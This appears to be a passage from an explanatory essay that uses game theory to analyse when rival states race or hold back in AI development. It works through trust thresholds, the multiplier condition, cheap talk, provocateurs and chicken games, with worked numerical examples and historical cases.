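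Two states avoid a race only if each trusts the other enough. Suppose Beijing is certain that Washington is an assurance type, but Washington puts only a 40% chance on Beijing being one, so Washington races. Beijing knows how little Washington trusts it, so it expects Washington to race and races too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires mutual trust, because a state that its rival fully trusts will still start a race if it does not trust that rival.

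### Fear of losing raises the bar

A state that is more afraid of losing the race needs more trust. Suppose losing is worth −3 instead of −1, with everything else unchanged. S falls from −2.2 to −3.9. P falls less, from −1.8 to −2.6, because a state that joins the race loses only half the time. The gap between them grows from 0.4 to 1.3, and the required trust rises to 1.3/1.8, or about 72%.

The table gives the required trust when one assumption in the example changes at a time.

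| Change to the assurance type | R − T | P − S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% |
| Losing is worth −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 26% |
| Losing is worth −3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Losing is worth −10 | 0.5 | 4.45 | 90% |
| Mutual-race risk is 22% | 0.5 | 0.22 | 31% |
| Catastrophe is worth −12 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 21% |

Fear of losing cannot turn an assurance type into a hawkish one, but it can greatly raise how much an assurance type must trust its rival before it will hold back. If it needs to be 90% sure of its rival, it will usually race as a hawkish state would.

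Fear of catastrophe mostly reduces the trust a state needs to hold back, because joining a race is less attractive to a state that thinks a mutual race is more dangerous or catastrophe worse. A higher lone-race risk makes racing alone worse, but it also makes holding back while the rival races worse. With the mutual-race risk at 20%, these effects happen to cancel out, so the required trust stays at 4/9 for any lone-race risk above 10%.

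Fear of catastrophe has the same effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but on a different scale. They describe their Trust world as one where the outcome depends on diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions. Applying the threshold to their formulas for equally capable states gives a required trust of about 79% if losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The required trust falls to 20% if losing control is five times as bad, and to 3% if it is eight times as bad. Two very frightened states in that model could therefore hold back even if each thought its rival was probably hawkish. The figures are this low partly because the loser of a safe race gets nothing in the model, whereas it suffers a loss in the numerical example.

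Estimates of the required trust therefore depend heavily on how bad it would be to come second. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited, which corresponds to a low S, was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He contrasted Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, with Austria, which might already be in grave danger by then. Americans disagreed in a similar way over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while advocates thought that would almost certainly be catastrophic.

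Jervis also observed that a state that is exploited can ultimately lose its sovereignty, and that this loss is worse when the states have very different values. In an AI race, a government that expects to live tolerably under a rival's technological lead needs much less trust to refrain from racing than one that expects to be at the rival's mercy.

### Why enough trust may not be enough

Trust is a belief about what the rival prefers, but a state's best choice depends on what the rival will do. Even if two assurance types are certain of each other's type, a mutual race is still an equilibrium, because each would race if it expected the other to.

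A state therefore has to consider both how likely its rival is to be an assurance type and how likely an assurance rival is to hold back. In the example, the product of these two probabilities must be at least 4/9 for the state to hold back. A state with a trust of 60% must be at least 74% confident that an assurance rival would hold back, while a state with a trust of 90% needs only about 49%. Even a state with high trust can doubt what its rival will choose, and Jervis described how such doubt can grow among Rousseau's hunters. If one hunter voices suspicion of the others, they become more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves.

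The order of moves can remove this second equilibrium. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version in which one state moves first and the other responds to what it sees. If the second state sees the first move correctly, an assurance type will match it. A first mover that holds back therefore gets 0 against an assurance rival and −2.2 against a hawkish one. If it races, it gets −1.8 against either. It should hold back if its trust is at least 18%, compared with 44% if both states moved at once. The second state needs no trust, because its rival has already chosen.

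A pause in AI development fits this version only if the rival can see the pause and respond before the first state can reverse it. If a state could publicly stop one project while secretly continuing another, its rival would still have to guess what it was doing, much as in the simultaneous game.

### Must a state assume the worst?

Realists in international relations disagree about whether states can trust each other enough to hold back. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think states usually fear each other too much to do so. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote several assumptions behind his view: great powers are rational, their main goal is survival, and they can never be certain of each other's intentions. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can.

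Uncertainty about a rival is not enough to show that a worried state must race. The assurance type in the numerical example can hold back even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hawkish. To show that it must race, an offensive realist has to add either that trust can never rise very far or that losing would be so bad that the state should hold back only if it is nearly certain its rival is not hawkish. If losing is worth −100 in the example, the required trust is 99%. In the model's terms, offensive realists reject the premise that trust varies enough between rivals to change what a prudent state does.

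Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gives one reason trust might stay low. Even a state that is certain of its rival's present intentions has to consider that the rival may become aggressive later, and it cannot guarantee its own future behaviour either. Suppose a rival is certainly an assurance type today but has a 5% chance each year of becoming permanently hawkish. After ten years, it has about a 60% chance of still being an assurance type. That chance is high enough for restraint in the original example, but not if losing is worth −3. A brief pause in AI development therefore requires less trust than a permanent one.

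Defensive realists such as Glaser are more optimistic. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) summarizes their view that two states wanting only security should not find it hard to cooperate if each knows this about the other. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder but does not by itself lead to the outcomes that offensive realists predict. Defensive realists reject the premise that trust must stay low, because they think rational states can find ways to reduce their uncertainty. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) supports this point with a model in which trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals.

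Defensive realists also doubt that being the only state to hold back is always ruinous. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* stresses Jervis's argument that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage, a state loses less by holding back while its rival arms. P − S is then smaller, so the state needs less trust to hold back. For AI, the equivalent question is how much harm a state with a lead could do to a rival that had held back.

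More information would not always help. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma in which both sides would give up expansion in return for security, but no arrangement can make both secure, as would happen if each felt safe only with a larger army than the other. If Washington and Beijing each felt safe only while ahead in AI, neither would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and no amount of trust would make them hold back.

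Offensive and defensive realists usually agree that states mainly want security. Acharya and Ramsay contrast both views with what Kydd calls "Bayesian realism", in which states have different aims and trust between them varies. Kydd's account explains why a reasonable state would be afraid. If every state were an assurance type and everyone knew it, trust would be complete, and the only remaining danger would be that states expected each other to race anyway.

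Kydd's account also suggests that tragic races, in which both sides would have preferred restraint, may be uncommon. Suppose two states each see a 40% chance that the other is an assurance type, these beliefs are accurate, and their types are independent. They race, but the probability that both are assurance types is only 16%. In the other 84% of cases, at least one is hawkish. Kydd argued that tragic spirals are probably a small share of real conflicts too, and that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

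A larger share of races are tragic when states are more afraid of losing. If losing is worth −3, two states race even when trust is 70%, and 49% of such races are between two assurance types. The share also rises when states are too pessimistic about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the same threshold applies whether or not a state's belief about its rival is accurate. If each state had a 90% chance of being an assurance type but its rival put the figure at 40%, they would race every time, and 81% of those races would be between two states that wanted to hold back.

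## Can a small doubt be enough, and can talks undo it?

In the models of trust described so far, all worried states have the same payoffs, so they can ignore a small chance that their rival is hawkish. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that if worried states differ enough in how worried they are, even a tiny chance of facing a hawkish rival can make every type race, so that restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

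The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined a householder going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he fears that the other is afraid of being shot, and so on.

### The game and the multiplier condition

Two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, where building corresponds to racing. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's.

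| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 0 | S = −d |
| **State races** | T = μ − c | P = −c |

Here d is the loss from being the only player without new weapons, and μ is the gain from being the only player with them. Both are positive and known to both players. Each player's cost is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which runs from 0 to a maximum c̄, which is less than d. F(c) is the probability that a player's cost is c or less.

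A player whose cost is below μ is hawkish, and one whose cost is above μ is an assurance type. If the rival races with probability p, a player with cost c prefers to race when

c < (1 − p)μ + pd

Racing therefore becomes more attractive as p rises, and more so for types with low costs. Baliga and Sjöström say that a distribution satisfies the "multiplier condition" if

F(c)d ≥ c for every c from 0 to c̄

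For a type with any cost of racing c, if every type with a lower cost races, the rival races with probability F(c). The expected loss from being left behind is then F(c)d. Under the multiplier condition, this loss is at least as large as c, so the type with cost c races too.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the condition holds, then for any positive μ the game has only one Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type races. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, the game also has an equilibrium in which some types hold back.

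### How the chain works

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1 and μ is 0.05. The 5% of types with costs below 0.05 race whatever they expect their rivals to do. Every other type therefore knows there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will race. At that probability, racing is better for any type with a cost below 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, so at least 9.75% of types race. Repeating the calculation with 9.75% raises the share to about 14.3%.

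Each step removes 5% of the types still holding back. After 14 steps more than half of all types race, and after 90 steps fewer than 1% hold back. No share short of 100% is stable. (Strictly, the theorem requires d to be above the highest cost. If d is 1.01, the chain reaches every type at the 40th step.)

In this example, 95% of types prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. When two states meet, there is about a 90% chance that both have this preference, yet they still race. If every worried state had a cost of 0.5, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of its rival racing below 47%, so a 5% share of hawkish types would not lead it to race. When costs are spread out, there is always a type with a slightly higher cost than the last one to start racing, and the chance of facing a racing rival is by then just high enough to make that type race too.

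Making hawkish types rarer lengthens the chain of reasoning but does not change the result. If μ is 0.01, so that 1% of types are hawkish, it takes 69 steps instead of 14 for half of all types to join. Both states can complete these steps before acting, so a longer chain does not delay the race. It does require them to reason further, since a government that stopped after two or three steps would see little reason to race.

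### Where the chain stops

The chain stops if too few types are close to joining. Suppose 5% of types still have costs between 0 and 0.05, but only another 5% have costs between 0.05 and 0.5. The remaining 90% have costs between 0.5 and 1, and costs are spread evenly within each group.

| Step | Share racing, costs spread evenly | Share racing, most costs high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 5.5% |
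| 3 | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 5.6% |

The share of hawkish types is the same in both columns. In the second, the multiplier condition fails because F(0.5) is only 0.1, well below the required 0.5. Worried states can therefore hold back, although an equilibrium in which everyone races also remains. The outcome depends on how many states are only slightly worried, as well as how many are not worried enough to hold back at all.

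The chain also depends on each state being unsure of the other's cost. Suppose Washington's cost became public while Beijing's stayed private. In the evenly spread example, if Washington's cost were at least 0.0975, as it is for about 90% of types, there would be an equilibrium in which Washington and every non-hawkish type of Beijing held back.

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) presents a later model that allows costs above d, so some states hold back whatever their rival does. These states start a second chain in the other direction. A state that is almost sure to hold back knows its rival might be one that never races, so it holds back too, and this reassures states that are slightly less worried.

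If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1, a third of types never race. The two chains then meet at a cost of about 0.136, so only 9% of types race. If costs run from 0 to 1.1, one type in eleven never races, and a third of all types race. Even a few states too frightened to race against anyone can therefore keep a race from being certain, provided their rivals know such states might exist.

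### Reading the cost as fear of catastrophe

In the AI case, c can stand for the catastrophic harm a state expects from racing. In the example where c is evenly spread, a rival might be anything from unconcerned to so frightened that racing seems as bad as being left behind. This reading depends on several assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption is that a state can avoid the danger by holding back. In the payoff table, a state left behind loses d, however much it fears catastrophe. In reality, it would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival's system, just as a disaster ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms.

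To make the danger shared, subtract c from S as well as from T and P. With the same numbers, the share of types that race rises from 5% to 10%, 16%, 25%, 38% and 66%, and reaches 100% at the seventh step. The chain is faster because holding back no longer protects a state from a racing rival's mistakes. This calculation assumes that a second racer adds no danger.

The original model also assumes that every state would rather join a race than be left behind, which rules out chicken types. It treats the states' costs as independent random draws, so Washington cannot infer Beijing's fear from its own. Baliga and Sjöström defend independence for weapons by noting that costs depend on a particular leader's aims and domestic politics. Two governments reading the same research on AI would probably have more similar fears. Citing work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, Baliga and Sjöström suggest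 that a shared component in the costs would not change the result if enough individual variation remained.

The cost c can reflect more than a leader's fear. A private benefit from weapons, such as prestige, has the same effect in the model as a lower cost, so a rival that learned only about the leader's fear could overestimate c.

### How costless messages can help

A treaty that nobody can enforce is cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. It is not obvious why such statements would help, since every type wants its rival to hold back and would say whatever made that most likely. Baliga and Sjöström show that if low-cost types admitted to being tough and high-cost types said they were peaceful, a race would still be certain. A tough state would rather pose as peaceful, because admitting it was tough would only prompt its rival to arm.

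They find a less obvious arrangement that works. Before acting, both players announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same time. "Very tough" types, which have the lowest costs, and "normal" types, which have the highest, say Dove. "Fairly tough" types, whose costs fall in between, say Hawk. If both players say Hawk, both hold back. If only one does, both race. If both say Dove, normal types hold back and very tough types race.

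In the model, d must be above the highest cost, so let d be 1.5, with μ still 0.05 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without talk, every type races. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give an equilibrium in which types with costs below 1/8 are very tough, those between 1/8 and 3/8 are fairly tough, and the rest are normal. The table shows what three types could expect from each strategy.

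| Cost of racing | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then race | Say Dove, hold back if the rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very tough) | −0.075 | **−0.069** | −0.213 |
| 0.25 (fairly tough) | **−0.188** | −0.219 | −0.250 |
| 0.80 (normal) | **−**0.600 | −0.769 | **−0.388** |

The very tough type poses as a Dove because this gives it the best chance of racing alone. The normal type says Dove because saying Hawk would lead to far more races, and it accepts the risk that a rival's "Dove" is a lie. The fairly tough type cares most about matching its rival's action. Saying Hawk usually leads to a race, but it removes the risk of being the only one to hold back and leads to mutual restraint if the rival also says Hawk. None of the three types could do better by sending the other message.

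Talks stop the chain because the fairly tough types, who would have spread racing from the very tough types to the normal ones, do not send the Dove message. After two Dove messages, each player sees a one-in-six chance that its rival is very tough and will race. At those odds, racing is better only for types with costs below about 0.29. The lowest cost among normal types is 0.375, so none of them gains by racing.

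How much this helps depends on how rare hawkish types are.

| Gain from racing alone (μ) | Hawkish types | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 45.3% | 15.6% | 39.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 67.5% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 87.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove the general result that the probability of a race approaches zero as μ does. In the example, however, a 5% share of hawkish types still leaves a 55% chance that at least one side races. Some one-sided races are unavoidable in any equilibrium where talk helps, because a hawkish state will not reveal that it is hawkish.

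States would not necessarily reach this equilibrium. Players can always ignore each other's messages, in which case every type races. In another equilibrium with informative messages, both players hold back only about half the time, even when hawkish types are extremely rare. The result also depends on types wanting different things from the conversation. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) find that free messages ordinarily convey nothing in a conflict where only one side sends them and all peaceful players have the same payoffs.

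Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of the three strategies. In 1912, Britain sincerely tried to limit battleship building, but Germany took a tough line and the race continued. In 1935, Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without intending to respect it. Ronald Reagan denounced the Soviet Union and later held successful arms control talks with it. A tough speech about AI might likewise come from a government that would accept restraint. The historical cases show that leaders have used such strategies, but not that they followed the model's reasoning.

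### When both sides doubt the danger itself

Acharya and Ramsay reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about talk. In their model, states are unsure about a fact that affects them both, such as whether military technology favours attack or defence. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favours attack and a stag hunt otherwise. Each state receives private evidence about this fact, and the evidence may be slightly wrong.

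Suppose a state will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose also that there is some least reassuring evidence on which either state would still hold back. A state with that evidence thinks its rival's evidence is equally likely to be more or less reassuring than its own. If the rival's evidence is less reassuring, the rival races. The state therefore sees at most a 50% chance that its rival will hold back, so it races too. This contradicts the assumption that it would hold back on that evidence, so both states race however reassuring or precise their evidence is.

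This happens even if both states are certain that they are in a stag hunt and each is certain that the other is certain. Doubt remains at some further layer of beliefs about beliefs. Acharya and Ramsay treat these layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions and don't claim that leaders reason through them all.

Whether the argument applies depends on the trust threshold. The assurance type in the original numerical example needed only 44% trust, so the argument would not show that it must race. The argument would apply when losing was worth −3, because that type then needed 72% trust.

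Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk. In a version with discrete evidence, no set of messages helps. In two versions with continuous evidence, talk fails if only one state speaks and has a finite number of messages. If both speak but each can choose between only two messages, they prove that talk fails when the states need more than 87.5% confidence to hold back, provided each always prefers its rival to hold back. They leave open whether a richer exchange could work.

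In Baliga and Sjöström's model, types differ in their costs. One player's cost does not affect the other's payoffs, and types with different costs want different things from talks. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, types differ mainly in how reassuring their evidence is. Types with bad evidence still want their rival to hold back, so they copy whatever message would persuade it.

A government's fear of AI depends on both its leaders' attitudes and their reading of the danger. How much leaders value victory, or how much risk they will accept, is private in Baliga and Sjöström's sense. How likely an AI system is to escape control is a fact about the technology, on which each government has imperfect evidence. Talks have a better chance if the main doubt is about leaders' attitudes than if it is about private readings of the danger, in which case public evidence may help more than assurances. Baliga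 and Sjöström mention research on related models in which a sufficiently precise public signal can make more than one equilibrium possible again. An assessment of AI risk that both governments trusted could serve as such a signal.

### Messages from people who want a race

Talk can also start a race. In their 2012 model, Baliga and Sjöström add an "extremist" who knows how willing one government is to race and can send a public message before both governments act. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. A "provocateur" is an extremist who wants that government to race and its rival to hold back.

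The relevant case is when racing is a strategic complement, meaning that each side is keener to race if it expects the other to. The provocateur gains nothing if the home government would race anyway or hold back regardless, so a provocation comes only when the government would race if it thought its rival probably would, but not otherwise. The rival understands this and expects the home government to race, so it races too unless it is a type that never does. The home government is then right to race, although it would have held back without the provocation.

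In the example with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, d = 1 and μ = 0.05, both sides race less than 1% of the time without a provocateur. With one, a provocation occurs about 32% of the time, and both sides race about 24% of the time. The provocateur's silence also does some harm, because the rival infers from it that the home government is not one of the in-between types, most of which would have held back. The rival then races about 16% of the time instead of 9%. Both governments would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their types.

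Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. The two governments might have done better to ignore the provocation, but neither could easily propose this, because a government planning to attack would also urge restraint, and a leader who fails to respond may look weak at home.

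A "pacifist", an extremist who wants the home government to hold back, cannot influence this game, because they would always send whichever message made the rival less aggressive. The results reverse if racing is a strategic substitute, meaning that each side is less keen to race when it expects the other to race. A provocateur then has no influence, while a pacifist can persuade the home government to back down, but only by making the rival bolder. The home government loses from this and the rival gains. If the home government treats racing as a complement but the rival might treat it as a substitute, a provocateur can still start a race as long as the rival is unlikely to treat it as a substitute. The provocation stops working once the rival is likely enough to back down when threatened.

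## When does doubt about the rival make a worried state hold back?

A chicken type would rather fall behind than take part in a mutual race, so the doubt about its rival that leads an assurance type to race can lead a chicken type to hold back. An assurance type facing another assurance type wants its rival to know it is worried, whereas a chicken type would usually rather seem unworried.

### Complements and substitutes

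Racing is a strategic complement for a state if a racing rival makes it keener to race, and a strategic substitute if a racing rival makes it less keen. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, distinguish the two by comparing what a state gains from acting aggressively when its rival does and when its rival doesn't. In the notation used here, a state that races instead of holding back gains P − S if its rival races and T − R if its rival holds back, so racing is a complement if P − S is larger and a substitute if T − R is larger.

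For the assurance type in the running example, P − S is 0.4 and T − R is −0.5, so racing is a complement. For the chicken type, the figures are −0.4 and 0.5, so racing is a substitute. For the hawkish type, both are 0.5, so it gains 0.5 from racing whatever its rival does.

With the example's stakes, the difference between the two gains depends only on the risks:

(P − S) − (T − R) = 9 × (2 × lone-race risk − mutual-race risk)

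Racing is therefore a substitute if a mutual race is more than twice as dangerous as a lone one, that is, if the second racer adds more danger than the first. The 9 is the size of the loss from catastrophe, and a larger loss makes the difference bigger but cannot change its sign.

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2017 model, by contrast, the size of the loss matters a lot. Two players dispute a territory, and either can challenge the status quo. Challenging is a substitute whenever the loss from conflict would be large enough. It is a complement only if that loss would be fairly small and the challenger has a large enough advantage in any fighting that follows. A player can avoid conflict by conceding, so the danger comes from both players challenging at once. But a state that gives way in an AI race is still exposed to its rival's system. If that exposure is large enough, racing can be a complement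 however bad the catastrophe would be.

A rival's response to a show of toughness depends on whether the game is a stag hunt or chicken. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that aggression in a stag hunt comes from fear, so toughness can cause escalation. In chicken, aggression comes from a lack of fear, so toughness can make the rival back down.

### The Bayesian chicken game

Let p be the probability that the rival races. A chicken type expects 0.5(1 − p) − 1.8p from racing and −1.4p from holding back. Racing is better when

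0.5(1 − p) > 0.4p

which means when p is below 5/9, or about 56%. The assurance type races when p is above 5/9. (The two thresholds coincide because the example's numbers happen to give gains of the same size with opposite signs.)

Suppose each state is hawkish with probability h and a chicken type otherwise, and both know h. Hawkish types always race. If h is above 5/9, the chance of facing a hawkish rival is enough by itself to make racing too dangerous for a chicken type, so every chicken type holds back.

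If h is below 5/9, the chicken types on both sides cannot all make the same choice. If they all held back, a state would face a racing rival only with probability h, and each chicken type would want to race. If they all raced, each would want to hold back. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both states follow the same strategy, chicken types race with a probability r that brings the total to exactly 5/9:

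h + (1 − h)r = 5/9

At that point a chicken type expects the same payoff from racing as from holding back, so it has no reason to change. If 20% of types are hawkish, r is 4/9. Both states then race in 25/81 of cases (about 31%), only one races in about 49%, and neither races in about 20%. A chicken type's expected payoff is −1.4 × 5/9, or about −0.78.

The table compares this game with one in which the worried states are assurance types. It assumes that assurance types hold back whenever an equilibrium allows it.

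| Chance that each state is hawkish | What assurance types do | How often chicken types race | Both race, if worried states are assurance types | Both race, if worried states are chicken types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Hold back | 56% | 0% | 31% |
| 20% | Hold back | 44% | 4% | 31% |
| 40% | Hold back | 26% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | Hold back | 11% | 25% | 31% |
| 60% | Race | 0% | 100% | 36% |
| 80% | Race | 0% | 100% | 64% |

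As hawkish types become more common, chicken types hold back more often. Until hawkish types make up 5/9 of states, this exactly offsets the extra hawks, so the chance of a mutual race stays at 31%. Beyond 5/9, chicken types already hold back all the time, so the chance of a mutual race rises with the share of hawks.

When two chicken types meet and each knows the other's type, both hold back only 20% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. This rises to 31% if each sees a 20% chance that the other is hawkish. If each sees a 60% chance, both always hold back, and each gets 0 instead of the average of −0.78 they get without doubt. Uncertainty alone makes these two states hold back, when they would often have raced if they had known each other's type. Two assurance types with the same doubts would race and get −1.8 each.

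### Why shared concern is not enough

Even if both states know that both are chicken types, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium when they play the game once. A state that expects its rival to hold back gets 0.5 from racing and 0 from restraint. Both would sign an enforceable agreement to hold back, since 0 is better than −0.78. Without enforcement, a chicken type that expected its rival to keep the agreement would be tempted to break it, while an assurance type facing another assurance type would not.

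The game also has equilibria in which one state races and the other holds back unless it is hawkish. Suppose 20% of types are hawkish, and both governments expect Washington to race and Beijing to hold back unless it is hawkish. A chicken type in Washington then gets 0.5 from racing with probability 80% and −1.8 with probability 20%, an average of 0.04. A chicken type in Beijing is certain to face a racing rival, so it holds back and gets −1.4. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium, and both exist whenever the hawkish share, h, is below 5/9.

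Fixed roles lower the chance of a mutual race in this example from 31% to 20%, because Beijing joins the race only if it is hawkish. They also rule out mutual restraint. The payoffs don't determine which government gives way, and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other does. If each acts on the equilibrium that favours it, both race.

A state that can visibly move first may be able to determine the outcome. If it holds back, either type of rival will race, leaving it with a payoff of −1.4. If it races, a chicken rival will hold back but a hawkish one will still race. Racing is therefore better unless the chance of a hawkish rival is above about 83%. Moving first lowers the trust an assurance type needs to hold back, but it makes racing more attractive to a chicken type.

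### When worried states differ in their costs

Governments do not usually decide by tossing a coin, but the 4/9 probability that a chicken type races can describe its rival's uncertainty about what it will do. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström again use private costs, so each type makes a definite choice that its rival cannot predict.

The AI example can work the same way. Suppose every state is a chicken type, but each also has a private cost of racing, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. A negative cost is a private benefit, such as prestige. In the symmetric equilibrium, states with costs below about 0.009 race and the rest hold back. Each state therefore sees about a 54.5% chance that its rival will race, close to the 56% in the game without private costs.

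If the costs vary enough, the equilibria with fixed roles disappear. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, look for conditions under which uncertainty about payoffs leaves only one equilibrium in stag hunt and chicken games. In their 2024 survey, the condition for evenly spread costs is that the range of costs exceeds the difference between P − S and T − R, which is 0.9 here.

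Suppose costs run from −0.5 to 0.5. About 10% of types are then hawkish, because their private benefit from racing outweighs the extra danger. Since at least 10% of types race, those with the highest costs hold back, so at most 91% race. Knowing this, some types with low costs can safely race, which raises the minimum to 18%. That lowers the maximum to 84%, and the minimum and maximum continue to converge until they meet at about 53%. Each step leads some states to race and others to hold back, whereas in the earlier model of complements each step only added states to the race.

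*Uniqueness, stability and comparative statics for two-person Bayesian games with strategic substitutes* gives conditions for such games to have only one stable equilibrium, not counting the same equilibrium with the players' roles swapped. An equilibrium is stable here if states that keep adjusting to each other's behaviour return to it after a small disturbance. With the narrow range of costs, the symmetric equilibrium is unstable. If Beijing's chance of racing rose from 54.5% to 56%, Washington's best reply would be to race 48% of the time. Beijing's best reply to that would be to race 84% of the time, and Washington would then stop racing. With the wide range, the same disturbance dies out. Fixed roles are therefore more likely between governments that know each other's payoffs fairly well.

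Making war more damaging can also make it more likely in these models. Baliga and Sjöström find that players who dread war more will concede more territory, which makes a challenge more tempting. In their 2017 version, the effect reverses once a player would concede everything, because the challenger then has nothing more to gain. The AI example lacks this perverse effect because the value of winning is fixed and doesn't rise with the rival's fear. If catastrophe is worth −12 instead of −9, chicken types race only if they think their rival is less than 29% likely to race. With hawkish types still 20% of the total, the probability of a mutual race falls from 31% to about 9%. The perverse effect would return if a state could use a lead in AI to extract more from a more frightened rival.

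### The incentive to hide concern

Suppose Washington is a chicken type and each government initially sees a 20% chance that the other is hawkish. In the symmetric equilibrium, Washington's expected payoff is −0.78. If Beijing learns that Washington is worried and concludes that Washington will give way, Beijing will race whatever its own type. Washington's best reply is then to hold back, which gives it a payoff of −1.4.

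Beijing does not have to draw that conclusion. Even after Beijing learns Washington's type, it is still an equilibrium for Washington to race and a worried Beijing to give way, or for both chicken types to randomize as before. So at 20%, the loss depends on Beijing taking concern as a sign of weakness and Washington expecting it to.

If hawkish types are common enough, a worried Washington cannot avoid a loss when Beijing learns its type. Suppose each government begins with a 60% chance that the other is hawkish. Worried (Chicken) types on both sides then hold back, and a worried Washington has an expected payoff of −0.84. If Beijing learns that Washington is worried, it knows that Washington still fears a hawkish Beijing and will stay out of the race. In the only equilibrium, even a worried Beijing therefore races, and Washington's payoff falls to −1.4.

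A chicken type can also gain by seeming hawkish. If Beijing put the chance of a hawkish Washington above 5/9 while Washington still put the chance of a hawkish Beijing at 20%, a worried Beijing would hold back. A worried Washington could then race and expect a payoff of 0.04 instead of −0.78. Every chicken type has this incentive to seem hawkish, so a rival has little reason to believe a government that merely says it is not afraid.

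Delegating the decision may be more convincing. Baliga and Sjöström find that in games of substitutes, a player gains by giving control to an agent who minds conflict less, a tactic they trace to Schelling. Suppose both governments know that both are chicken types, and each can publicly appoint an official who will always race. If only Washington appoints one, it gets 0.5 and Beijing gets −1.4. If both do, each gets −1.8. If neither does, each expects −0.78. These payoffs are ranked as in chicken, so the choice of whom to appoint is itself a game of chicken.

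### Crises in which one side misread the other

Peace activists brought the game of Chicken into the study of international crises. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits Bertrand Russell with first comparing the arms race to the teenage dare, in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport with the payoff table, in 1965. The political scientist Glenn Snyder then compared Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma in "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics" (1971). He and Paul Diesing later wrote *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which tested several theories of crisis bargaining against sixteen cases (Zagare 2018, *The Deterrence Project*).

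*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) describes Snyder and Diesing's book as an extended reinterpretation of crisis bargaining in light of payoff structures. Assigning payoffs to each side in a crisis raises the question of whether the governments had judged each other's payoffs correctly. Mathematical models of that doubt became widely used in the field later. In 1990, O'Neill still counted the techniques for incomplete information among the fairly recent inventions behind a first surge of models.

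In January 1778, Joseph II of Austria sent troops into Bavaria, expecting to occupy territory unopposed because he thought Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight. Frederick did fight, and the War of the Bavarian Succession followed. Baliga and Sjöström cite this case, from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, as an example of a state underestimating its opponent's willingness to fight. In the terms used here, Joseph thought Frederick was a chicken type, but Frederick behaved like a hawkish one.

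Joseph's gamble may have been reasonable even though it led to war. A state with the chicken payoffs in the example would gain on average from moving first if the chance of a hawkish rival were below about 22%, even if holding back would have preserved the peace. It would still meet resistance in up to a fifth of such gambles. Joseph misjudged Frederick's resolve, but the case does not show what odds he gave of Frederick fighting, or whether he would have backed down if he had known that Frederick would.

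Two sides can also end up at war when neither wants it. In the 1750s, the French and British sent expeditions and built forts in the disputed Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims. Local commanders acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, fighting began, and neither government found a way to back down. The single game of chicken leaves out this gradual loss of control. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, instead models chicken as a game that unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship.

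### Can a state with public debates hide its fear?

Few governments may be able to convince a rival that they are reckless. An open society may have little chance of hiding its concern about AI, because a rival can read its scientists' open letters, follow its legislative hearings and see polls of the public's fears.

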